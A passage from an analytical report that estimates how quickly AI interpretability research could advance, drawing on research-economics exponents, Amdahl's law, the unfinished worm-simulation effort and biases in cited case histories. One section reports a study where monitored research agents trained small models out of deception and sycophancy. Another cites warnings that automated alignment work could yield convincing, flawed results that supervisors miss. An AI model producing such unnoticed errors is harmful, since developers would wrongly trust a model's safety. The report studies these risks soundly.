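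*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates of this exponent and found an average of only about 0.2. "Stepping on toes" is economists' term for researchers duplicating each other's work. At 0.2, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 15 per cent, and doubling the speed takes 32 times as many researchers.

Individual estimates vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values from 0.10, in a study of the United States and Germany, to 0.85, in one of Porter and Stern's several calculations for OECD countries. Most of the studies based on American patents give values between 0.12 and 0.34.

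There is reason to expect a value higher than 0.2 for interpretability. Sequeira and Neves found that estimates tend to be higher when economists measure research effort by labour, such as headcount, than when they measure it by spending. Some extra spending may just push up the price of research.

The estimates are also shaky. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. One difficulty is deciding whom to count. For computer chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrower count usually grows much faster. Interpretability has the same problem, since the count of 122 full-time staff in 2025 excludes most academics.

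An exponent of 0.5 is a reasonable middle value for interpretability, but it would be hard to rule out anything between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Coordination and serial steps

Duplication is only one reason large groups are inefficient. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large operating system project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of the people who train them, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team, from 45 pairs among ten people to 1,225 among fifty.

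Suppose each person spends 1 per cent of their time keeping up with each colleague. A team of 10 then gets as much done as 9.1 people who don't need to communicate, and a team of 50 as much as 25.5. A team of 80 gets as much done as only 16.8, so adding 30 people to the team of 50 slows the project down. Managers avoid the worst of this by splitting people into small teams, which works as long as the problem can be split into parts that the teams can work on separately.

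There is some evidence of this overhead in science. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) finds that scientists' output rises less than proportionally with their number of co-authors, and attributes this mainly to the effort of managing large groups. The shortfall was smaller for the most successful scientists, which the paper interprets as a sign that management skill matters.

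Serial steps impose a stricter limit. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed this out in 1967 for machines with several processors, and the same formula works for people:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Here *s* is the share of the work that is serial and *n* is the increase in the number of workers. If a fifth of the work is serial, adding workers can speed up the project at most fivefold, because that fifth still takes as long as before. A project that would have taken 30 years will still take at least six.

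| Increase in people | Exponent of 0.2 | Exponent of 0.5 | Amdahl's law, one fifth serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4-fold | 1.3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 100-fold | 2.5 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 4 | 32 | 5 |

An exponent of 0.5 is the more pessimistic assumption until the number of researchers has grown sixteenfold. Beyond that, Amdahl's law is more pessimistic, because only Amdahl's law caps the speedup. The difference matters little for hiring, since few fields grow a hundredfold in a decade, but it matters a great deal for AI systems that can run in thousands of copies.

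### The worm that nobody has simulated

The attempts to simulate the nervous system of *C. elegans* are a good test of the two positions. The worm has only 302 neurons, biologists published its wiring map in 1986, and the goal is to predict the whole system. An essay in the magazine Asterisk sets a demanding standard for success. The simulated worm should behave like a real one from the same starting conditions, respond the same way when poked, and not drift further from reality over time.

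People have been trying for more than 25 years:

| Date | Project | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | A model of how the worm moves | Covered movement only |
| About 1997–1998 | Projects at the University of Oregon and in Japan | Published plans but never got going |
| 2004 | Virtual *C. elegans*, Hiroshima University | Simulated the circuits for movement and responded to pokes on the head |
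| 2011–2012 | Nemaload, at MIT | Abandoned |
| 2011 onwards | OpenWorm, an open-source project | Still running, with no faithful simulation |
| 2024 | A Chinese model of brain, body and surroundings | Covers 136 neurons, zigzags forward and cannot learn |

The Hiroshima team didn't know how strongly the worm's neurons affect one another, so they used machine learning to find values that made the model react like a worm. Later projects often filled gaps in the same way. A model fitted this way can show the behaviour its team chose without producing it the way the worm does. This report takes its account of the 2024 model's limits from *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, an essay by a former worm researcher who had spent four years asking experts why nobody can build a worm.

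David Dalrymple started Nemaload because he thought the wiring map was the wrong place to begin. He compared it to a circuit diagram with all the components erased and only the wires left. He wanted to use light to disturb single neurons in living worms thousands of times, while software chose the next neuron.

In 2011 he expected to finish in two or three years, and wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a later review of these projects on the forum LessWrong, records that, when pressed, he put the chance of a complete simulation at 76 per cent by June 2014 and 99.8 per cent by the start of 2020. He left the project in 2012, and the problem is still open.

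His forecast came in reply to Jeff Kaufman, whose post *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* had reviewed the earlier attempts. Kaufman reached the opposite conclusion from the same history. Because 25 years had not been enough to emulate a worm, he thought emulating a human brain was probably hundreds of years away. But he also noticed that groups tended to try for a while and then move on, which makes the 25 years a poor measure of how hard the problem is.

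### What could more researchers have fixed?

There are three explanations for the long delay, and extra people would have helped with them to different degrees.

**Few people worked on it.** Nemaload was largely one researcher's project, and OpenWorm began with several contributors. Nobody has counted their hours, but even ten people working full time from 1997 to 2025 would have put in 280 researcher-years, less than the low estimate for interpretability. Dalrymple later wrote that he wouldn't have had to cancel Nemaload if he'd had $1 million to start with. That would pay for five researcher-years at $200,000 each.

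**The instruments for recording a whole worm brain were not available until about 2013 to 2015.** Before then, researchers relied on patch clamping, which according to Asterisk could record about three neurons at once. Better fluorescent proteins for optical recording arrived between 2013 and 2015, and microscopes fast enough to follow the whole brain arrived in 2014 and 2015.

A large workforce could have recorded every pair of the worm's neurons with the old method, though at great expense. The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs. Recording three neurons at a time covers three pairs, so a complete set would need at least 15,150 dissected worms. At one worm a day on 200 days a year, that is 76 years of work for one laboratory, or about a year for 76 laboratories. But even a complete set of recordings from dissected worms couldn't have shown how the whole nervous system works while the animal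 crawls and feeds.

More people building simulations would not have removed this obstacle, but more people building microscopes and proteins might have. OpenWorm's members depended on tools that others were developing, so the wait was serial for them but less so for neuroscience as a whole. Whether a step counts as serial therefore depends on who belongs to the project.

**The data are still missing.** By 2023, another team had done almost exactly the experiment that Dalrymple proposed, activating single neurons around 9,000 times, but this still didn't provide enough data to model the whole worm. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* explains that the existing datasets are too small and come from different animals, so researchers can't match one worm's activity to its own wiring and molecules. Even the 1986 wiring map combined several worms.

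More researchers could fix much of this, because different laboratories can record different worms at the same time. Asterisk's essay calls for data from thousands of individuals. A laboratory that tests two worms a day on 200 days a year would need ten years for 4,000 worms, and ten such laboratories would need one year. Examining the molecules and wiring of the same animals afterwards would take longer, but people can divide that work too.

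If we count the 18 years from 1997 to 2015 as waiting for instruments, and the ten years since as work that extra people could have shared, then 64 per cent of the delay was serial. By Amdahl's law, unlimited staff would have made the project at most 1.6 times faster. If extra toolmakers could have halved the wait for instruments, that limit would rise to 3.1 times.

The Human Brain Project is a reason not to assume that money would have been enough. It won about €1 billion from the European Union in 2013 to simulate a human brain, enough for 5,000 researcher-years at €200,000 each, but it did not produce the simulation. However, a human brain is far harder to simulate than a worm, and Asterisk's essay also blames vague goals.

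### New plans for the worm

The plans from 2025 and 2026 mostly try to solve the data problem. The Transmitter proposal is to activate neurons one by one while recording all the others, and then map the molecules and connections of the same worm. Researchers would test the resulting model by making the same change in it and in a real worm, such as removing an ion channel (a pore that lets charged particles into a cell). The plan in Asterisk is to use machine learning to work out the properties of every neuron and connection from recordings of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think that specialised research organisations and start-ups may suit such work better than academic laboratories.

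OpenWorm has also published a roadmap with dates (OpenWorm, 2026). It describes a simulation with 302 identical neurons and 95 muscles, in which a standard run covers 15 milliseconds of movement. The next scientific goal is to replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct types by September 2026. Touch responses should follow by December, and the final goal is a complete worm of 959 cells.

Some steps in the roadmap have to be done in order. Researchers can't add chemical signals between neurons until they have distinct neuron types, because the signals act differently on each type. They can't add the types until the project has working software for running and checking simulations. OpenWorm estimates that this software needs about 133 hours of work, yet the roadmap names nobody to lead any of its five parts. Although the steps are serial, one full-time employee could end this delay in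 less than a month by that estimate.

### Which steps in interpretability are serial?

Interpretability researchers don't have to wait for microscopes, but some of their work also has to happen in order.

**New concepts.** Barez and colleagues trace how ideas in AI interpretability built on one another. In 2014, researchers made pictures of what an image network's layers respond to. A series of studies from 2017 argued that networks contain features people can recognise. Work on circuits from 2020 treated those features as parts of larger computations, which nobody could have done before having the idea of a feature. By mid-2024, *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to separate the mixed activity of another network into features, worked on models with billions of parameters.

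Even if ideas have to come in a fixed order, more researchers can shorten the wait between them. Sparse autoencoders build on mathematical work that goes back to at least 1996, so part of the delay was waiting for somebody to see that it applied. If each researcher has a 1 per cent chance per year of making such a connection, ten people will wait about ten years on average and a hundred people about one. This assumes they don't all pursue the same idea.

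**Training researchers.** Newcomers need time to learn, and a fast-growing field has many of them. On the low estimate, interpretability grew from 64 people in 2024 to 122 in 2025, so at least 48 per cent of its 2025 workforce had joined within the past year. But this delay is short compared with a decade of biological research. The experienced AI safety researchers recruited for a 2026 Anthropic study had worked in the field for an average of only two and a half years.

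**Waiting for new models.** Nobody can study a model before a company has trained it, and hiring more interpretability researchers doesn't get it trained sooner. The wait would matter less if all models worked the same way, but Barez and colleagues expect larger models to develop forms of reasoning that researchers can't yet trace.

**Human judgement.** Someone has to decide whether an explanation is right and what to test next. Different people can judge different prompts in parallel, at a few hours per prompt, unless one experiment depends on what someone concluded from the last. If each round takes a day of thought, 200 successive rounds take 200 working days, however many people are available.

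### Does AI labour remove these steps?

AI systems could add far more labour than hiring can. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and set five to work on each problem:

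1. Other agents surveyed the published research and wrote a summary.
2. Each research agent proposed a way to train the model out of the behaviour. A monitor checked its code for forbidden shortcuts.
3. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on several tests.
4. The agent posted its result where the others could read it, and tried again for up to 48 hours.

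Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human participant. At those rates, 2,000 hours would cost $8,000 for an agent and $300,000 for a participant. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, less than a participant cost for one hour, though this excludes the cost of the chips.

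The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their failures, whereas the humans had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

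For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' proposals used the same basic method, and for power seeking 95 per cent did. More copies of one model may add less than the same number of people with different backgrounds, although Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of the ideas and how well the agents did.

How much adding researchers speeds up interpretability depends on the step. The time needed to train new researchers is the easiest delay to remove, because a developer can copy a working AI agent, and each copy can immediately read a summary of past research.

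AI can also shorten the work that follows a new model's arrival, although that work can't start until the model exists. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, the Sonnet 5 agent tried more than 50 solutions and raised the early version's score on a test of its behaviour to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

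AI systems do less well at choosing what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the work that human researchers went on to publish. The AI systems chose many of the same tasks and general methods, but reached only 18 per cent of the human level at matching specific ideas. Experts who judged the proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to those with ideas that no human shared, though such ideas could still be original.

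*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly. It asked AI models which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

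Both percentages are uncertain. With only 92 pairs, a model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction, so even Fable 5 may have done no better than chance. The human figure uses a randomly chosen researcher's score for each proposal, so the two scores in a pair could come from different people. For the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

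The 92 pairs were also unusually clear cases. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that researchers had discussed, judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before discussion, estimated agreement was only 53 per cent. Human judgement of research is therefore unreliable as well as slow, and adding more judges would not settle most disagreements quickly.

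Chen and colleagues' agents didn't need this kind of judgement, because a program scored every attempt. Interpretability has no equivalent score for whether an explanation is correct. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe how AI systems automating such work could produce convincing research with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had made a model safe. This could happen even if the AI systems weren't trying to deceive anyone.

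Human judgement is likely to limit AI labour the most. If it makes up a fifth of the work and AI speeds up everything else a hundredfold, research goes 4.8 times faster. If AI also halves the time that judging takes, research goes 9.3 times faster. Better tools for checking explanations could therefore speed up research more than another thousand agents would.

### The deadline is a date

Calendar time matters even if years are a poor measure of difficulty, because people want to understand AI systems before much more capable ones arrive. An estimate in researcher-years is useful for planning only after someone converts it into calendar years.

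Suppose the current field would need 20 years to reach some goal, and the deadline is five years away. The work has to go four times faster. Starting from the estimated 148 to 303 people in 2026, the field would need to be this large:

| Parallel-research exponent | Increase needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.7-fold | 840–1,700 |
| 0.5 | 16-fold | 2,400–4,800 |
| 0.2 | 1,024-fold | 150,000–310,000 |

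All of these people would have to start on the first day. If the field instead keeps growing by 21 per cent a year and the exponent is 0.5, the job will take about 11 years. If serial steps take up more than five of the 20 years, the deadline cannot be met by hiring more people.

AI labour could grow much faster than 21 per cent a year, but it would also help the people who build more capable AI. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research may speed up less, because its hardest problems may appear only when a model works on its own for days, while capability researchers get results more easily. Suppose that, without AI, interpretability would reach its goal in 20 years and the deadline would arrive in ten. If AI made interpretability three times faster and capability research five times faster, the goal would be almost seven years away and the deadline two. Interpretability researchers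 would then be 30 per cent of the way to their goal by the deadline, compared with 50 per cent without AI.

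## Are the cases people cite a fair sample?

A comparison with biology depends on which projects it includes, and people don't choose those at random. Textbooks record the famous successes, and critics cite the famous failures as warnings. People still bring up Dalrymple's attempt to simulate the worm, partly because he had been so sure it would work. Far fewer have heard of the worm projects in Oregon and Japan that never got going. People usually don't cite projects that took an ordinary amount of time or stopped when their leader changed jobs.

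This makes it easy to support either optimism or pessimism with cases whose dates are roughly right. An optimist can cite the genetic code, which matches three-letter stretches of RNA to the building blocks of proteins and which biologists deciphered between 1961 and 1966. A pessimist can cite retinal direction selectivity, the way some cells in the eye respond to movement in one direction but not in the opposite one. Biologists needed about half a century to explain it.

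Muehlhauser found the same habit when he reviewed long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. People argue for such forecasting by listing a few old forecasts that look prescient, or against it by listing a few that failed badly.

Writers also borrow cases from each other. *Failures in technology forecasting?* points out that Toby Ord, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell all used the same four stories to argue that experts can badly misjudge how far away a technology is. Some of the stories are weaker evidence than they sound. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and a few years later he was overseeing one. But when asked at the time what he meant by "remote", he said ten per cent, and events with that probability do sometimes happen. A commenter replied that anyone who heard only the word "remote" would still have been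 misled.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Suppose biologists have worked on 1,000 problems that resemble interpretability (an invented number). If 5 per cent of them took more than 40 years, there would be 50 slow cases, and if half did, there would be 500. A writer looking for four slow cases would find them either way, so the four cases give almost no evidence about how common slow problems are.

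Four slow cases drawn at random would be very strong evidence for the second history over the first. The chance of drawing them is about 1 in 160,000 in the first history and 1 in 16 in the second, which makes them about 10,000 times as likely in the second.

Choosing cases by their outcome has misled careful researchers too. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested the arguments of three well-known political science studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three.

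Hand-picked cases can still refute a sweeping claim. The genetic code proves that biologists don't always need decades, and the worm proves that a complete wiring map doesn't guarantee a working simulation. But we can't tell from hand-picked cases how common such results are.

Lists about interpretability itself have the same weakness. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott support their complaint about poor returns with five examples, all of them disappointments. One is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter for a network's decision. In 2020, researchers found that the maps barely changed when they set some of the network's layers to random values. Another is a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning vanished when researchers tried a different set of sentences. These failures are good reasons to distrust particular methods, but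 they don't show what share of interpretability research fails. Christopher Potts's list of successes is biased in the opposite direction.

### Leaving out the unsolved problems

A *censored case* is a problem that is still unsolved when someone counts the cases, so we know only the minimum time it will take. The attempt to simulate the worm is one example. Censored cases have no final duration to average, so people tend to leave them out, which makes problems look quicker to solve than they are.

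In an invented example, a field has ten problems. Researchers solved four, after 5, 8, 20 and 50 years, and the other six are still open after 40 years each.

| Method | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the six open problems | 83 ÷ 4 | About 21 years |
| Pretend researchers solved the six in year 40 | 323 ÷ 10 | About 32 years |
| Assume a constant chance of solution each year | 323 ÷ 4 | About 81 years |

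The third method assumes that the chance of solving a problem is the same every year. The ten problems have been open for a combined 83 + (6 × 40) = 323 years, and researchers solved four of them in that time. The estimated chance of solving any one problem in a given year is therefore 4 ÷ 323, or about 1.2 per cent. The average wait is 1 divided by that chance, or about 81 years.

Because the estimate rests on only four solutions, its standard 95 per cent range is wide, from about 30 to 300 years. It also assumes a constant chance, which leaves out several things that matter more than this statistical error.

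Problems differ in difficulty. In the example, researchers solved two of the ten problems in the first ten years, during which the problems were open for a combined 93 years, a rate of 2.2 per cent a year. They solved two more over the remaining 230 combined years, a rate of 0.9 per cent. Two solutions in each period are too few to prove anything, but we would expect a fall like this if the easy problems were solved first. The remaining six would then take longer than the average suggests, and if one of them has no solution, its true average time to solution is infinite.

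The calculation also counts years when nobody worked on a problem as years of work. If people worked on each unsolved problem for only ten of its 40 years, the total falls to 83 + 60 = 143 years of work, and the average to about 36. This may have happened with the worm simulation, since groups tended to try for a while and move on.

Missing cases are less of a problem in gene catalogues, because these include every gene whether or not anyone knows what it does.

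### Choosing the dates

The five-year period for the genetic code starts in 1961, when Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei deciphered the first three-letter unit, or codon. Several other starting dates are reasonable, but all the periods end in 1966, the year the US genome institute NHGRI gives for the solution.

| Start | What happened | Years to 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | Biochemists recognised the making of proteins as a research problem | Roughly 20 |
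| 1953 | George Gamow, a cosmologist, proposed a coding scheme based on the new model of DNA | 13 |
| 1955 | Severo Ochoa made the first synthetic RNA, the material the later experiments used | 11 |
| 1961 | Nirenberg and Matthaei deciphered the first codon | 5 |

The first two dates come from *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered*, a history of how biologists have used the idea. Starting in 1961 leaves out the search for a method. Nirenberg's team modelled its later experiments on the 1961 one, so the five years mostly measure how long it took to work out the other 63 codons once a method existed. The equivalent for interpretability would be to start counting only once researchers have a method that reliably gives correct explanations.

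Some people expected the work to go even faster. The National Library of Medicine's *Translating the Code of Life and the Nobel Prize, 1962-1968* quotes a 1961 New York Times prediction that biologists would crack the code "before the year is out". A biology professor recalled in 1966 that Francis Crick had also expected a complete solution in 1961, but the professor still called the pace "miraculously fast".

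The retina's fifty years start in the early 1960s, when researchers first described the direction-selective cells. Optimists date the genetic code from the arrival of the decisive method. If we dated the retina the same way, we would start when researchers could trace the relevant wiring in detail, and most of the fifty years would disappear. Published durations for the worm's wiring map also vary depending on the starting point chosen.

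Hendrycks and Hiscott are also inconsistent about when interpretability began. They refer to "over a decade" of mechanistic research and later to "the past decade and a half" of interpretability projects. The second phrase may cover a wider field, but the earliest dated work on their list is from 2015. If we count from the first work on circuits, in 2020, the field was only five years old when they wrote.

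### Changing the endpoint afterwards

A problem can also be reclassified as solved or unsolved because people change what they count as a solution, as happened with the retina.

*Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* (2014) opens by calling motion detection a classic problem that had gone unsolved for 50 years, then offers a solution based on wiring. Starburst amacrine cells have long branches that receive input from two types of cell. The type that connects near the centre responds later than the type that connects further out. When something moves outwards along a branch, it triggers the slow inputs first and the fast ones afterwards, so their signals can arrive together and add up. Movement inwards spreads the signals out.

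Five years later, in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses* (2019), Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues used genetically altered mice to remove the starburst branches' preference for one direction. The cells that receive signals from those branches still responded selectively to direction. Hanson and colleagues concluded that a second mechanism works in parallel, based on differences in when excitation and inhibition arrive.

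Huang, Taylor and Protti (2026), in *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs*, list findings that still conflict on whether the excitatory signals differ with direction. They injected artificial signals into mouse cells and found that sharp selectivity required differences in both excitation and inhibition.

So the same problem can have at least three durations:

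| What counts as a solution | Date | Years since the early 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the main signals that make the cells selective | 2002 | About 40 |
| A wiring-based model of where the selectivity begins | 2014 | About 50 |
| An agreed account of how all the mechanisms combine | Not yet | More than 60 |

Another question is which animals to include. Most of this work used mice and rabbits. According to *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* (2022), earlier researchers had searched hard for the same signal in the primate retina without finding it. In 2014, someone interested mainly in human eyes could have said that the work had barely begun.

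The genetic code, by contrast, can look quick because its endpoint was narrow. In 1966 biologists finished a table of 64 codons, which doesn't explain how genes produce an organism's form, and they still don't know what many human genes do. The New York Times had described the code more broadly in 1961, as one that "determines the form and function of every living thing". An optimist who cites the five years should apply an equally narrow endpoint to interpretability.

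Whether Anthropic's work on rhyming counts as a success also depends on which question we choose. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they investigated. They couldn't tell whether Claude had not planned the rhymes in the other half or their tool had missed the features. They established that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how it chooses its rhymes in general.

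### Which genes do biologists study?

Selection begins before anyone writes about timescales, because researchers choose what to work on. The best evidence comes from *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), in which Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues asked whether a gene's own properties could predict how many papers biologists had published about it.

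They collected 430 properties for each gene, either calculated from its sequence or measured in genome-wide experiments. They then trained a machine-learning model on 90 per cent of the genes and used it to predict the number of papers on each of the other 10 per cent, repeating this with different random splits. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Using only 15 of the properties gave a correlation of 0.61. These 15 include the gene's length, how much RNA and protein cells make from it, and how badly mutations in it affect people or cells.

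Many of these properties make a gene easier to study with older methods. For example, a protein that cells make in large amounts is easier to detect. History mattered as well:

- The 16 per cent of genes that had appeared in the literature by 1991 still accounted for 49 per cent of it in 2015.
- When the model also included the number of papers on related genes in other species, the correlation rose to 0.87.
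- About 27 per cent of human genes had never been the main subject of a paper.

Biologists do favour important genes to some extent. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to be sensitive to damaging mutations or to have known links to human traits, but the differences in how much they were studied were much larger. Stoeger and colleagues also found that the share of genes with focused studies was growing at a constant rate, and estimated that biologists would need at least five more decades to study every gene adequately.

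*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) finds that little-studied genes often appear in the results of large experiments, but researchers drop them when they summarise the results and write the paper. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) similarly reports that genes linked to COVID-19 by large experiments received little attention unless biologists had already studied them more than most. That paper appeared early in the pandemic, so some follow-up work may not have been published yet.

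This selective attention distorts timescales in both directions. The genes that biologists have explained were often convenient to study, so an average based on them underestimates how hard it is to explain a typical gene. But a gene that has gone unexplained for thirty years may have had nobody working on it, so treating all that time as evidence of difficulty can make the gene seem harder to explain than it is.

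It is unclear which effect is larger. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014) examined genes that are active mainly in the brain and found that researchers had largely ignored nearly a sixth of them. The ignored genes didn't differ noticeably from the well-studied ones on any measure tried, which points to neglect. In yeast, however, the genes that remain uncharacterised are much less likely to have an obvious effect when deleted, so some of them are harder to characterise. Stoeger and colleagues found existing data that could help someone begin experiments on about 83 per cent of the human genes that lacked a paper of their own.

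### Interpretability's published cases

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own case studies, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample" because the limits of their tools determined what they could find. The case studies are also all successes, although about three in four of the prompts they tried gave no satisfying insight.

The researchers fixed the labels and groupings of features before they measured the effects of interventions, and they tried to run the tests only after choosing the case studies. These precautions make it harder to adjust an explanation until it fits, but they don't make the chosen prompts typical. The researchers also believe they found mechanisms nobody would have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgement because they didn't register their guesses in advance or run a blinded comparison.

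Their estimate of speed also covers only the cases where the method works. In those cases, they write, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, before further testing. These times exclude the failed attempts, which the earlier estimate of $1,200 per explained prompt includes.

### A better way to choose cases

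The remedy is to make the choices before looking at the outcomes. For biology, it could work like this:

1. Find an old source that listed open problems before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as a review of neuroscience from 1980. Include every problem that meets a written definition, for instance "explain how a named group of cells produces a named behaviour".
2. Write down what would count as a solution to each one.
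3. Date every problem by the same rule, such as the first publication that posed the question.
4. Look up what happened. Keep the unsolved problems, with the number of years so far, and note how many people worked on each problem and when.
5. Estimate the timescale with a method that can handle unsolved cases.

A list of open problems overrepresents problems that take a long time to solve, because those that biologists posed in 1975 and solved in 1978 would not be on a list from 1980. The usual correction is to calculate the yearly chance of a solution only from 1980 onwards, when researchers can see both successes and failures.

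Nobody seems to have done this for biological reverse engineering, but the research group AI Impacts did something similar for mathematics (Bergal 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and, if it had been resolved, when. In 2020 it updated the list and kept the conjectures that were still open.

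They analysed the dates with the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which calculates the share of problems still open at each age without assuming a constant chance of solution. In the earlier example of ten invented problems, researchers solve one in year 5, which leaves 90 per cent open. They solve one of the remaining nine in year 8, which leaves 80 per cent, and one of the remaining eight in year 20, which leaves 70 per cent. The records of the six unsolved problems end at year 40, so only one problem is left in the data when researchers solve it in year 50, and the estimate drops to zero. That zero is almost meaningless because it depends on a single problem, whereas the 70 per cent at year 40 uses all ten.

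For the conjectures, the resulting curve closely matched a constant yearly chance of being resolved, with a half-life of 117 years, so half would still be open 117 years after they were proposed. On that curve, mathematicians resolve about 6 per cent of conjectures within ten years and about a quarter within fifty. The average wait is longer than the half-life, at about 169 years, because a few conjectures stay open for centuries.

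Bergal warns that the list contains only conjectures people remember. The true half-life is longer if people remember old conjectures more easily when somebody has solved them, but the half-life for ordinary conjectures is shorter if conjectures become famous because they are hard. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

The yearly chance that an open conjecture is solved has also changed since 2020. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a growing community around Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of whose active members joined in the autumn of 2025. One of the most prolific, Wouter van Doorn, works in customer support and never quite finished a master's degree in mathematics. AI systems now solve open problems too. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers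 recalls spending considerable time on two problems that GPT 5.6 Pro then solved at the first attempt. A half-life based on centuries of unaided work is therefore a poor forecast for a conjecture that is open today, and a half-life taken from biology would be a poor forecast too if AI takes over much of the research.

The 117 years shouldn't be applied to interpretability in any case, because a proof has a much clearer endpoint than an explanation of a network. The method does apply, though. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) already provides a usable list. Researchers could freeze that list now, agree on what would count as solving each problem, and check every year which ones remain unsolved.

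### Somebody still has to choose the list

A critic could reply that this procedure only moves the bias, because somebody still has to choose the year (1980), the field (neuroscience) and the kind of problem (explaining a group of cells). Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that we can classify an event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification.

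Interpretability belongs to many classes. It is an attempt to reverse engineer a system that nobody designed part by part, which suggests comparing it with neuroscience. It is also research on a system that people can record completely and copy at will, which they can't do with brains. And it is a young field that has grown quickly, like many fields unrelated to brains. Each class could give a different timescale. Relying on judgement instead of frequencies doesn't avoid this problem. Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, run into versions of it too.

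Whether a sample is biased also depends on the comparison someone wants to make. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a paper on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that people arguing about bias often disagree about which comparison is appropriate. For example, a complete list of yeast genes is a fair sample of yeast genes but could be a poor sample of the problems interpretability researchers face.

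Fixing the list first leaves much less room for choice, although the critic is right that no procedure can produce a neutral list. A writer who can pick any four cases out of 1,000 can get almost any average. One who must include every case in a chosen class has far fewer options, and others can calculate the results for the classes the writer rejected. If neuroscience gives 80 years and another defensible class gives 15, a forecaster should report both figures and explain which class resembles interpretability more closely.

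It also helps to forecast many problems instead of one. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the difficulty of choosing a reference class when people make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. "When will researchers understand neural networks?" is a single case. With a list of fifty open problems, forecasters could use several reference classes to predict how many of the problems will be solved in the next three years, and then see which class came closest.

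## How would one convert a biological decade into interpretability terms?

A conversion has to adjust for the number of people, how many experiments they can run, and how hard the problem is. The formula below is an untested illustration made for this report. It is more useful for finding out which unknowns matter than for estimating a date.

interpretability time = biological time × (biological researchers ÷ interpretability researchers)^exponent × (biological throughput ÷ interpretability throughput)^elasticity × relative difficulty

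Biological time runs from a chosen start to a chosen endpoint, and the interpretability project must have the same endpoint. The first bracket corrects for the number of researchers, using the parallel-research exponent. If interpretability has fewer researchers than biology, the bracket is greater than 1 and the work takes longer.

The second bracket uses the throughput elasticity to correct for experiments. Throughput must mean experiments per researcher or per team of a fixed size, because a total for the whole field would count extra people twice. Cost per intervention has no bracket of its own, since cheaper interventions help by letting people run more of them.

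Relative difficulty is how many times as long the interpretability problem would take as the biological one if both groups had the same number of people and the same throughput. A value of 1 means the two problems are equally hard.

### One case worked through

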